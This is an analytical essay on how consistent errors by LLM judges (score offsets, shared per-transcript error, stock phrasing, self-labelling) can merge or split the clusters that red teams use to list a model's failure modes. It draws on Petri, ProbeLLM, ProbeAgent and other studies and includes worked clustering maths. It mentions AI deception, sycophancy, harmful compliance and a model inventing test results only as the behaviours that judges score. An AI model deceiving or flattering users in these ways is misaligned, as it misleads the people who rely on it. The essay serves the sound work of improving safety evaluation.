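# Systematic judge bias and the clustering of model failure modes

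## Judges, score vectors and clusters: the background

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI model misbehave to find its faults before users do. Red teams now automate much of this work, and one campaign can produce hundreds or thousands of transcripts, each recording a single test conversation or task. To turn these into a short list of the distinct ways the model fails, researchers use a second language model, called the judge, to score or describe each transcript against a written rubric. They then group similar transcripts with a clustering algorithm and name each group.

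A judge that errs in a consistent direction can cause the clustering to merge two distinct problems or split one into two. Developers who rely on the resulting list of failure modes may then fix one problem and miss another, or spend effort on a distinction that exists only in the judge's scores.

### From transcripts to failure modes

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model turns the seed into a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools, and a judge model scores the finished transcript. In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models. The documentation of the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in dimensions, or qualities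 to score, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The judge scores each dimension separately from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites specific messages.

Clustering is a further step that can start from the judge's written comments as well as its scores. For example, *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reduced 700 written descriptions of failed conversations between AI agents to 16 themes.

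Researchers hope to find failure modes this way. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure mode from a failure case, which is a single test that the model gets wrong. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of failure cases with a common mechanism. It concerns how the model fails rather than the topic of the conversation, so a model that wrongly reassures one user about a rash and another about a contract may be failing in the same way both times. Huang and colleagues point out that a cluster may mix several mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation, so it is only evidence for a failure mode.

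One transcript can also show several failure modes. Most clustering methods simplify this by putting each transcript in only one group. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) allows for several by having the judge check each mathematics transcript for three kinds of failure independently. It takes every failure label from one prompt and one judge model, so any consistent error by that judge can affect the whole set.

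### Scores as points in space

The list of a transcript's scores on all dimensions is its score vector. Here are four invented transcripts, scored from 1 to 10 on three dimensions:

| Transcript | Deception | Harmful compliance | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Each row gives the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The straight-line distance between A and B is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4, and between C and D it is about 1.7. A and B are each at least 6.4 from both C and D, so it is easy to see that the transcripts form a deceptive pair and a harmfully compliant pair. With a thousand transcripts and 38 dimensions, nobody can group them by eye, and the choice of algorithm starts to matter.

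### How the algorithms form clusters

K-means, the simplest of the common methods, needs the number of clusters in advance. It picks that many starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Suppose it starts with A and B as the centres. C and D are both nearer to B, so the first pass wrongly groups B, C and D together. The mean of those three is about (4, 5.7, 2.3). B is closer to A than to that mean, so the second pass correctly pairs B with A and C with D. According to *Clustering*, part of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, k-means suits compact, round groups and does badly on elongated ones. Its result also depends on the starting centres, so analysts often run it several times.

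A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes the whole cloud of points as a weighted sum of bell-shaped components:

p(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_K f_K(x)

Here p(x) is the density of points at position x, each f is one component, and the weights w add up to 1. Every component has its own centre and its own covariance matrix, which sets its width in each direction and its tilt, so a GMM can fit stretched clusters that k-means fits poorly. The usual fitting procedure alternates between computing the probability that each component produced each point and using those probabilities to re-estimate the centres, covariances and weights. A transcript can therefore belong 80% to one component and 20% to another, though analysts usually assign it to the more likely one.

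The number of components, K, is still open. Analysts fit the model for a range of values and compare the fits by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Baudry, Raftery and colleagues (2010), in *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering*, write it as

BIC(K) = log-likelihood − (ν/2) × log n

where ν is the number of free parameters and n the number of points. The highest value wins. (Some papers reverse the sign, and then the lowest wins.) In three dimensions an extra component adds ten parameters: three for its centre, six for its covariance matrix and one for its weight. With 1,000 transcripts, it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 5 × log 1000, or about 35, to be worth including.

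DBSCAN groups points by density and does not need a preset number of clusters. The analyst chooses a neighbourhood radius and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point. To build a cluster, the algorithm starts from any core point, adds every point within the radius, and repeats this from each new core point it reaches until it finds no more. It then starts another cluster from a core point it has not yet used. Points that are not within the radius of any core point are labelled "noise". With a minimum of two points (counting the point itself) and a radius of 2, the four transcripts form the two expected pairs. At a radius of 1 all four are noise, and at a radius of 7 they form a single cluster.

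That sensitivity to the radius is a weakness, especially when one failure mode fills a tight region and another a loose one. HDBSCAN avoids it by covering all radii. It first finds each point's core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour for some chosen m. It then replaces the distance between any two points with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated points away from everything else. The algorithm connects all the points in a tree of minimum total length, cuts the links from longest to shortest, and keeps the groups that stay intact over a wide range of cuts. Groups below a minimum size count as noise.

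A mixture method counts components and a density method counts dense regions, so the two counts can differ even when the scores contain no error. As Baudry and colleagues explain, BIC selects the number of components needed to approximate the density well, which is not necessarily the number of clusters. A curved or lopsided cluster may need two or three components to describe it. In one of their simulated datasets, BIC correctly found six components, but four of these overlapped in pairs to form two crosses, leaving four visible clusters. The usual remedy, component merging, joins components that overlap strongly. Density methods have a different weakness, which is that they can join two dense regions into one cluster when a thin bridge of points connects them.

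### Comparing two groupings

To see whether judge error has changed a clustering, researchers need to compare two groupings of the same transcripts, such as one from the judge's scores and one from trusted human scores. The Rand index measures their agreement as the share of all pairs of transcripts that both groupings put in the same cluster or both put in different clusters. It uses pairs because researchers cannot count matching labels when the labels are arbitrary and "cluster 1" in one grouping may be "cluster 3" in the other.

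scikit-learn gives an example with six items. Let the true failure modes be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the clusters found be 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. Six items make 15 pairs. Both groupings put two of these pairs together (the first two items and the last two) and both keep eight apart, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. That sounds respectable, but random groupings with the same cluster sizes would average 0.56. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the clustering has closed:

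ARI = (0.67 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.24

Identical groupings score 1, chance agreement scores about 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

The ARI does not show which kind of mistake lowered it, and some mistakes can lower it much more than others. If the clustering in this example had only split one transcript off from the second mode, the ARI would be 0.71, but if it had put all six transcripts in one cluster, the ARI would be 0. The ARI is therefore best read alongside the number of clusters.

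### How a judge can be wrong

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Pankowska and Oberski (2020), in *The effect of measurement error on clustering algorithms*, explain its main forms using the example of an income survey. If some people report a little too much and others a little too little, with no pattern, the error is random. It averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. Systematic error has a pattern. Everyone may overstate their income, or the overstatement may depend on whether someone else answered on the person's behalf, or it may grow with the income itself. A judge can err in all of these ways. It may score everything a point too high, score only the long transcripts too high, or understate how bad the worst cases are.

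A single formula can hold these possibilities together:

observed score = offset + scale × true score + shared error + random error

The offset and the scale belong to the judge and may differ between dimensions. The shared error belongs to one transcript and is the same on all its dimensions. The random error is separate for every score. For example, if the true score is 6, the offset 1, the scale 0.8, the shared error +1.5 and the random error −0.3, the judge reports 1 + 0.8 × 6 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 7. A positive offset means the judge generally tends to score high. Specialists in rating use the term severity for a general tendency to score high or low. A scale below 1 means compression, where the judge uses less of the range than it should. The shared error covers both halo and subset shift. In halo, one overall impression of a transcript pulls all its scores together. In subset shift, some transcripts,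 such as the long ones, get the same extra amount on every dimension.

The formula comes from research on diet, where people misreport what they eat. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) starts from purely random error and adds a constant shift, a scale on the true value, and errors that stay correlated when the same person reports again. *Validation of the Oxford WebQ Online 24-Hour Dietary Questionnaire Using Biomarkers* (Greenwood, Hardie and colleagues, 2019) gives each person their own bias, which persists from one questionnaire to the next. For judges, the transcript replaces the person and the dimensions replace the repeated questionnaires. The analogy is rough, because a real judge's overall impression may affect deception scores more than sycophancy scores, and a score already at 10 cannot go any higher.

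The "true score" is an idealisation too. Nutrition researchers can check some answers against urine samples, but the best available reference for a transcript is usually careful human scoring. Some dimensions may hardly have a stable meaning. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three judge models score the same Petri transcripts and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 for the misbehaviour under test, but never above 0.15 for how realistic the scenario seemed.

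### Two meanings of "errs the same way"

A judge may err the same way on every transcript, an error the formula represents as the offset. If the judge adds 1 to all twelve scores in the table above, every score vector moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the distance between A and B is still 1.4.

The judge may instead make the same error on every dimension of one transcript, which is the shared error. Suppose the judge scores B three points too high on every dimension because B is long, and scores the other transcripts correctly. B moves from (7, 2, 2) to (10, 5, 5), and its distance from A grows from 1.4 to 4.1, although the tested model's behavior has not changed.

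A real judge can easily have both a constant offset and an error that is shared across dimensions but varies between transcripts. If a judge scores half the transcripts one point too high on every dimension and the other half three points too high, the offset is the average excess of two points, and the shared error is the remaining plus or minus one. Every score is too high, but only the shared error changes the transcripts' relative positions, and it causes most of the trouble in clustering. Scoring more dimensions does not help much, because random errors partly cancel across dimensions while a shared error moves all of a transcript's scores in the same direction.

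There is good evidence that language-model judges make errors of this kind. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 judges on student essays and measured how strongly the errors that remained after calibration were correlated across an essay's traits. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For human raters, it was close to zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. Because the study used essays rather than red-team transcripts, it establishes that the problem exists but not how large it is in safety testing.

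Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in human raters in 1920. A common precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs and has the judge read the whole rubric at once in others. Judging each criterion separately may well weaken the influence of an overall impression. It is less likely to remove an error caused by a feature of the transcript, such as its length, because the judge reads the same transcript each time.

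## Choosing what to cluster, and where the judge enters

A clustering algorithm needs numbers, and a red team can get them from a transcript in three ways. It can use the judge's score vectors. It can have the judge write a short description of what went wrong and then embed that description, which means using another model to convert it into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Or it can embed the transcript itself.

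Even a team that embeds raw transcripts usually relies on a judge somewhere. Before clustering, a judge often decides which transcripts count as failures. After clustering, a language model usually names the groups. Errors in selecting failures add or remove points, errors in the scores or descriptions used for clustering move points, and errors in naming mislead readers about groups that may be sound.

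### The gate

Suppose a campaign produces 60 transcripts of one failure mode. Careful human scorers would rate the misbehaviour 7.5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The team clusters only transcripts that score 7 or more. If the scores follow a bell curve, an accurate judge would pass about 69% of the transcripts, or about 41.

If the judge is lenient by 1.5 points, the average falls to 6, the gate sits one standard deviation above it, and only about 10 transcripts get through. If the team runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15, those ten cannot form their own cluster. The algorithm either labels them noise or absorbs them into a neighbouring cluster, and the failure mode is missing from the list. The expected number of transcripts that get through drops below 15 once the judge is lenient by about 1.2 points.

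The error here is a constant offset, which leaves the distances between transcripts unchanged. It does no harm if the algorithm receives every transcript, but it does considerable harm if the algorithm receives only those above a fixed score. It also removes a larger share of some failure modes than others. Under the same lenient judge, a more severe mode with a true average of 8.5 would go from 56 transcripts to 30, still easily enough to form a cluster. The resulting list would be missing the moderate problems, and nothing in the clustering output would show that they were missing.

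A judge that scores too high creates the opposite problem. If 1,000 harmless transcripts have a true average score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, about one passes the gate with an accurate judge, but about 67 pass with a judge that adds 1.5 points. That is enough to make a "failure mode" out of acceptable behaviour.

In *ADVERSABENCH*, Khandelwal (2026) had three judges check the same 45 responses from a deliberately weak model, one per test prompt. One judge passed one response and the other two passed three each. These totals are close, but the judges disagreed on a third of the instruction-following tasks and on none of the reasoning tasks. A gate's reliability may therefore depend on the kind of failure.

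Losing even a few failures matters because real clusters can be small. ProbeLLM, an automated testing system built by Huang and colleagues, found between 10 and 19 clusters in each of four tested models, with an average of only 11 to 14 failures per cluster. When tasks have checkable answers, a team can avoid the problem by using a program to decide which responses count as failures. This doesn't work for deception and sycophancy, which have no answer key.

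### Score vectors and labels

A score vector contains a transcript's scores on qualities that someone chose in advance. The judge's errors are fairly easy to study here because the scores are numerical and a team can compare them directly with human scores. The formula for offset, scale, shared error and random error applies without changes.

Clustering on score vectors cannot separate failure mechanisms that no scoring dimension distinguishes. A model that invents test results and a model that conceals an earlier mistake might both score 8 for deception and 2 for everything else. No clustering method can separate them, because their score vectors are identical. Adding a dimension for each mechanism helps, but the team must already suspect that mechanism.

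Some teams use yes-or-no labels instead of scores, and the same kinds of error appear there. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents that carry out digital tasks, the judge assigns one or more failure codes to each failed run. It is told to include a code whenever the failure partly matches the description, and to err on the side of inclusion. This may work well for counting how many runs show each problem to any degree, but for clustering it is a consistent bias toward yes on every dimension. If one run fails mainly through bad planning with a trace of tool misuse, and another fails mainly through tool misuse with a trace of bad planning, an inclusive judge gives both runs the same two codes, so clustering can't distinguish them.

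The same judge reads a shortened record that omits screenshots and cuts most observations to a fixed number of characters. If the decisive mistake is visible only in a screenshot, even an excellent judge will tend to pick the wrong code for every run of that kind.

The judge's identity can matter too. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 195 of the mathematics transcripts labelled in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. It also labelled those 195, under a prompt that said a different model had written them. If a judge labels its own writing more leniently, the labels on those transcripts share an error that the other labels lack.

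### Descriptions written by the judge

Written descriptions can capture a mechanism that nobody listed beforehand. ProbeLLM is a good example of how this works:

1. A verifier model, GPT-5.2, compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer. Only wrong answers go forward.
2. GPT-5.2 writes a description of the error, based on the mismatch between the two answers.
3. ProbeLLM joins this description to the text of the problem, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small converts the result into an embedding.
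4. HDBSCAN groups the embeddings and labels the rest noise.
5. A language model describes each cluster. It sees a few failures from the centre, plus some from the edge, each paired with a similar problem that the tested model got right.

The embedded text includes the error description because embeddings of the problems alone tend to group by subject. But the description also makes the judge's wording part of the data. The embeddings of two different mistakes move closer together if GPT-5.2 describes both as "misread the constraint", and those of a single recurring mistake move apart if it describes that mistake in two ways.

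The problem text also still influences the clusters. When the researchers tested GPT-5.2 itself, one cluster centred on "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", a specialised topic in physical chemistry. That sounds much more like a subject the model is weak in than a way of failing.

The gate in this system looks reliable. Five human annotators agreed with the verifier on every case they checked, and they rated about 94% of the reference answers correct. The grouping is more open to doubt, and Huang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for it.

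The first is a sensitivity analysis. They varied HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 3 to 15, and the number of neighbours it uses to estimate density from 1 to 9. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they computed the share of all settings in which the pair stayed together. The average ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across four tested models. They call this highly stable, which seems generous at the lower end, where these pairs stayed together in only slightly more than half of the settings on average. Some of that instability is unavoidable, because raising the minimum size turns small clusters into noise.

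More importantly for judge bias, every setting used the same error descriptions. If GPT-5.2's wording had merged two failure modes, they could have stayed merged in every setting, and the consistency score could still have been perfect. Testing the judge would require changing it, for example by having another model write the descriptions, and then comparing the clusters.

The second piece of evidence is an "intruder" test. Annotators saw five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the failures in a cluster have something in common that people can recognise, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism, because an annotator can also spot an intruder by its subject. The researchers matched the intruder to the other four by topic difficulty where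 they could, but a chemistry question still stands out among four history questions of equal difficulty.

The test is also poor at catching splits. If the judge's wording had divided one failure mode into two clusters, annotators would struggle only when the intruder came from the other half, which would be rare with a dozen clusters to draw from. A cluster that merged two mechanisms could also pass, as long as the two looked more like each other than like the intruder.

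Both results apply only to failures that HDBSCAN assigned to a cluster. For the five tested models with reported figures, it labelled between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures as noise, and those could include a missing failure mode.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents and gives the judge an even larger role. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a structured explanation of each failure, covering the mistake, when it happened, what triggered it and what the agent should have done. When the embeddings of two explanations are neither clearly similar nor clearly different, the same model may also decide whether the two failures share a mechanism.

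Linking failures through these pairwise decisions can group A with C because each resembles B, even when A and C have little in common. To guard against this, ProbeAgent requires each group's members to be more similar to each other, on average, than any member is to an outsider. On a set of 961 failures, the full method found 505 groups. Without the requirement, it found 23, one of which contained 650 failures. The judge's decisions were the same in both runs, so the grouping rule can determine whether a modest number of false links stays harmless or merges most of the data.

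The opposite worry is that many groups may be fragments of the same failure mode, since the 961 failures are split into 505 groups, an average of fewer than two per group.

### What stock phrases do to embeddings

Language models tend to reuse phrases, and a judge that has to describe hundreds of failures may open every description with the same few words. This could pull the embeddings together. The argument below, which is based on geometry and not on an experiment with judges, suggests that the harm depends on where the phrases appear.

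The usual measure of similarity between embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two failures with the same mechanism have a cosine of 0.6, and two unrelated failures have a cosine of 0. Now add the same stock phrases to every description, and treat them as an extra component at right angles to the rest:

| Length of the shared component, relative to the specific one | Cosine, same mechanism | Cosine, unrelated |
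|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

A rule that joins any pair with a cosine above 0.75 would join the unrelated failures in the last row. K-means and HDBSCAN would be less affected because they depend on relative distances. In every row, the unrelated pair's cosine is two and a half times as far from 1 as the related pair's. Stock phrases that appear equally in every description therefore act like a constant offset in scores.

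A stock phrase does more harm when the judge writes it in place of the detail. If "failed to verify its work" describes both a forged result and a skipped test, no later step can recover the difference between them. A phrase also does more harm when the judge uses it only for some transcripts, such as long ones. It then draws those transcripts together and can split a failure mode into cases with the phrase and cases without it, much as subset shift does in scores.

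ProbeAgent subtracts the average embedding of all the descriptions before comparing them, to reduce the effect of shared wording. In the example, this would bring the cosines back to roughly 0.6 and 0. It would not help with a phrase that appears in only half the descriptions, because subtracting the average leaves half of the phrase's effect in the descriptions that contain it and an equal and opposite effect in the rest. The gap between the two groups stays the same.

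Evidence from another field shows the concern is realistic. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) applied k-means to embeddings of official documents and found that the great majority of cluster centres contained boilerplate. Adding clusters uncovered more templates. Civil servants reuse templates far more strictly than a judge model reuses phrases, so the effect on failure descriptions is probably smaller.

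Freyaldenhoven (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* He had a language model write a 500-word economic profile of each of 363 American metropolitan areas, embedded the profiles and grouped them with k-means. The groups separated local employment trends more sharply than groups based on industry and demographic data did. Model-written descriptions can thus preserve real structure. Red teams, however, rarely have comparable data to check their clusters against.

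### Embedding the transcript itself

Embedding the raw text keeps the judge's wording out of the features and preserves details that a judge might overlook. Unfortunately, it also preserves everything else, including the subject, writing style and format of the conversation.

*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) embedded every sentence of a model's mathematical solutions and clustered the sentences with HDBSCAN. One resulting cluster, "calculating total costs", is a step in solving a problem, and the model might fail at it in several ways. To find out which steps were unreliable, the researchers counted every sentence in a solution as part of a failure if the final answer was wrong. The answer key was objective, but using it to label individual sentences introduced errors. If one mistake in a ten-sentence solution makes the final answer wrong, the nine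 sound sentences also count against the steps they belong to.

Clusters of red-team data also tend to follow subject matter. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran HDBSCAN on embeddings of successful harmful requests and of the tactics used with them. They found 14 groups of requests, such as fraud and privacy violations, and 9 families of tactics.

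Embedding models also have systematic errors. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites recent findings that embeddings become more similar to one another as texts get longer. Two long transcripts may therefore look alike whatever happened in them. A team that switches from judge scores to embeddings because the judge overrates long transcripts could still end up with clusters based on length.

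Clustering the same transcripts twice, once using the raw text and once using short descriptions written by a judge, is a useful check. The descriptions largely avoid the length problem but introduce the judge's vocabulary. If a group appears in both clusterings, the judge's wording probably didn't create it, though the subject matter might have, since it affects both inputs. A group that appears only in the descriptions needs a closer look, because the judge may have spotted a real mechanism or invented one.

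### Naming the clusters

*The Collaboration Tax* shows how much can depend on the names. In the study, two copies of a model each got half of a puzzle and had to solve it by exchanging messages. A program scored the answers, so no lenient judge could pass a wrong answer and drop it from the failures. GPT-4o mini then wrote an open-ended description of what went wrong in each failed conversation, using a neutral prompt that listed no failure types.

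The researchers converted the resulting 700 descriptions into numbers with TF-IDF. This older method gives more weight to words and two-word phrases that occur often in one description but appear in few others. A phrase that appears everywhere counts for little, which gives some protection against stock wording. But TF-IDF treats "did not check" and "failed to verify" as unrelated because they share no words.

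K-means with cosine similarity then produced 16 clusters of 19 to 109 descriptions. The researchers chose 16 because it was the smallest number at which each cluster was dominated by a single family of puzzles. That choice favours groups based on the task, and each of the 16 clusters has a different puzzle as its most common source. An agent that skips a check in a maze and one that skips a check in a graph puzzle could easily end up in separate clusters because one description mentions walls and the other mentions triangles.

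GPT-4o mini also named the clusters. If it called every failure of spatial coordination a "verification" failure, readers would see one problem where the clustering had found several. As a precaution, the researchers banned a list of generic words from the names, including "verify", "communicate", "share" and "calculation". They did not measure how much merging the ban prevented.

The ban only partly worked. One name still contains "verify", and ten of the 16 refer to a missing or inadequate check, using "confirm", "check", "validate" or "verify", as in "moved without confirming layout" and "assumed pairs without validation". These names are more specific than "verification failure" because they mention what the agents should have checked. But the ban seems to have led the model to use synonyms rather than different explanations. Perhaps most of these conversations did fail for lack of checking,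 or perhaps GPT-4o mini gives that explanation whenever a conversation goes wrong. We can't tell which from the names, because the same model wrote the descriptions they were based on.

A bad name doesn't change a cluster's membership, but it can affect every later step. In this study, the researchers used the names and the most central transcripts to sort the 16 clusters into four stages of a conversation. They then wrote a yes-or-no question for each stage and had a judge answer all four for every conversation. Human experts later agreed reasonably well with the judge's answers. That agreement supports the four questions, but it doesn't show that the 16 clusters were right.

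ProbeAgent tests names more strictly. A description must fit every failure in its group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it; otherwise the group gets no description. This should catch vague names such as "failed to verify", which would fit too many failures outside the group. But the check is only as reliable as the model that performs it, which is again GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some researchers leave out the separate clustering step. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares the usual approach, which clusters embeddings and then describes each group, with giving GPT-4o all the failures and asking what they have in common. The second approach is simpler, but because GPT-4o groups and names the failures in one step, a reader cannot check the groups separately from the names.

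The three main pipelines divide the work as follows:

| Pipeline | Gate | Text behind the features | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | GPT-5.2 with a reference answer | Problem text and GPT-5.2's error description | A language model |
| ProbeAgent | Executable task checker | GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Scoring program | GPT-4o mini's description | GPT-4o mini |

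When one model fills several roles, its errors can reinforce each other. A judge that attributes most failures to poor checking will write descriptions that cluster around poor checking, and will then rate that name a good fit for the clusters. Agreement between the steps is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are accurate. Having a different model name the clusters is a simple safeguard, provided that it reads the original transcripts, because errors in the first judge's descriptions would otherwise carry over into the names.

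## Working out which biases merge or split clusters

A judge's error changes the clusters only if it changes the distance between groups of transcripts relative to the scatter within each group. Some errors don't change this ratio, some split one failure mode into separate clusters, and some merge two failure modes into one. A few lines of algebra usually show which of these an error will do. The algebra here assumes each failure mode is a bell-shaped cloud of points, so the results are predictions from a simplified model, not measurements of real judges.

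### Level, shape and the two-peak condition

A score vector's level is the mean of its scores, and its shape is what remains after subtracting that mean from each score. Transcript A in the earlier table scored (8, 2, 3), so its level is 4.33 and its shape is (3.67, −2.33, −1.33). Psychologists devised this split to compare people's test results. According to *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980), Cattell proposed it in 1949, with a third part called scatter for how widely a person's scores range, and Cronbach and Gleser developed it in 1953. For judge bias, it is simpler to count scatter as part of the shape.

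The squared distance between two transcripts splits in the same way, where p is the number of dimensions:

squared distance = p × (difference in level)² + squared distance between shapes

Transcripts A (deceptive) and C (harmfully compliant) have the same level, so the distance between them comes entirely from shape. Level mostly reflects how badly the model behaved overall, and shape reflects the kind of misbehaviour.

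An error that is equal on all dimensions affects only the level. When the judge overrated the long transcript B by three points on every dimension, the level part of B's squared distance from A rose from 1.33 to 16.33, while the shape part stayed at 0.67.

Whether two groups look like one depends on their separation, D, which is the distance between their centres in units of the spread within them. If every dimension has the same independent spread σ, D is the straight-line distance divided by σ. This σ includes real differences between transcripts of the same failure mode as well as the judge's random error. If scores on different dimensions vary together, the general formula is

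D² = dᵀΣ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the centres and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. This is the Mahalanobis distance. It gives less weight to a difference that lies in a direction in which the points already vary a lot.

Suppose two groups follow bell curves of equal size and spread, with centres D standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. The midpoint is D/2 standard deviations from each centre. If D is more than 2, both curves bend upwards there, so the combined density dips at the midpoint and has two peaks. If D is less than 2, both curves bend downwards there and the groups form a single hump.

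Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, proved that this threshold holds in any number of dimensions when the groups have equal covariance matrices. Unequal group sizes raise the threshold. By their formula, a group with 20% of the transcripts needs a separation of about 3 to form its own peak, and one with 10% needs about 3.3.

A separation of 2 is only a minimum, and the dip is shallow just above it. At 2.5 the density at the midpoint is still 87% of the density at the peaks, and at 3 it is 64%. A few hundred transcripts could easily fail to show the dip at 2.5.

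Real groups can also share a peak. Ray and Lindsay fitted one mixture component to each of three sets of Egyptian skulls, dating from 4000, 3300 and 1850 BC, and the combined mixture had a single peak. A density method would find one group, while a mixture method could find several components with enough data.

### The same offset on every transcript

Let the judge add an offset b to every score vector. The difference between any two transcripts is then

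(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

so the offset cancels. It cancels even if b is larger on some dimensions than on others. Straight-line distances and covariances stay the same, so k-means (from the same starting transcripts), Gaussian mixtures, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN all return the same clusters as before.

The four exceptions are a fixed gate before clustering, which lets through too few or too many transcripts; a ceiling on the scale, which squeezes high scores together; cosine similarity; and the pooling of several judges.

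Cosine similarity depends on where zero is. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 3 to every score turns them into (4, 3) and (3, 4), and their cosine becomes (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, so two opposite profiles now look almost identical. If the judge adds two points to every score for transcripts A and C, their cosine rises from 0.53 to 0.74. A rule that joins transcripts above a fixed cosine could merge their failure modes solely because of those added points.

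Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each transcript's mean score before computing the cosine. This removes an offset that is equal on all dimensions, but not one that differs between them. It also ignores how serious the misbehaviour was. The profiles (9, 3, 3) and (3, 1, 1) have a correlation of 1, although the first may record an elaborate lie and the second a slight exaggeration. In *The Comparative Efficiency of Three Test Designs for Measuring Similarity Between Persons*, Warrington (1953) reports that Cronbach and Gleser warned about this kind of loss in personality tests that force everyone's answers to have the same mean and variance.

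Pooling scores from different judges causes problems because each judge may have its own offset. If one judge scores half the transcripts accurately and another scores the rest 1.5 points too high, the offset no longer cancels when the algorithm compares transcripts scored by different judges.

Hamer and Cunningham (1981) encountered this problem in a study of occupations, *Cluster Analyzing Profile Data Confounded with Interrater Differences*. Different analysts had rated 50 jobs, usually one analyst to a job, and the researchers tried to recover six known occupational groups. Clustering by cosine misplaced seven jobs and clustering by correlation misplaced eight, while the three distance measures tied, each misplacing more than 13. The cosine and correlation measures also agreed much better with people's direct judgements of how similar the jobs were.

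Hamer and Cunningham thought differences between the analysts probably explained the result. They did not isolate that cause, and the skewed scores in their data may have contributed. Many of their scores were low, which may have made cosine similarity perform better. Petri's scale starts at 1, so cosine similarity has a misleading zero point even when the judge is accurate.

### The same error on only some transcripts

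Now let the judge add δ points to every dimension, but only for the long transcripts, which make up half of one failure mode. The centres of the long and short halves differ by δ on each of p dimensions, so the distance between them is √(pδ²), or δ√p. Dividing by the spread gives

D = δ√p / σ

The halves form two peaks once D exceeds 2, which happens when δ exceeds 2σ/√p. With ten dimensions, this threshold is 0.63σ. If scores within the failure mode have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an error of slightly less than one point on the long transcripts is enough.

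The two groups would be hard to notice on any single dimension, since the evidence for them appears only when all ten are considered together. With δ at 0.63σ, the extra amount accounts for only about 9% of the variance in deception scores, and a histogram of those scores would show one ordinary hump.

Scores within a failure mode are rarely independent, however. A transcript that is unusually bad on one dimension may be unusually bad on others too. If every pair of dimensions has a correlation of ρ within the mode, the variance along the direction of the shift grows by a factor of 1 + (p − 1)ρ, and the threshold becomes

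δ > 2σ × √[(1 + (p − 1)ρ)/p]

| Dimensions | Smallest δ for two peaks, independent scores | Smallest δ for two peaks, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15σ | 1.63σ |
| 10 | 0.63σ | 1.48σ |
| 38 | 0.32σ | 1.43σ |

Adding dimensions makes a false split much easier when scores are independent, but barely easier when they are strongly correlated. A team using all 38 of Petri's dimensions is therefore most at risk if those dimensions measure different things.

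The threshold also depends on the size of the affected subset. If only 20% of the transcripts are long, the centres must be about 3σ apart, which raises the ten-dimension threshold from 0.63σ to 0.94σ. The judge may also be less consistent on long transcripts. If their scores have twice the spread, Ray and Lindsay's formula for groups with proportional covariance matrices requires the centres to be at least 2.44 times the smaller spread apart before any mix of long and short transcripts can produce two peaks. With ten independent dimensions, δ must then be at least 0.77 times the smaller spread.

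K-means does not use peaks to form clusters, so an analyst who sets the number of clusters one too high may find long and short transcripts split into separate clusters well below these thresholds.

Takagishi, van de Velden and Yadohisa (2019), in *Clustering preference data in the presence of response‐style bias*, point out that some survey respondents habitually choose the ends of a rating scale, and that analysts can mistake a cluster of these people for a group with distinctive opinions. In red teaming, a cluster of transcripts that the judge overrated could likewise look like a separate, more serious failure mode. Pankowska and Oberski found in simulations that systematic error was particularly damaging when it affected every variable, as it does here.

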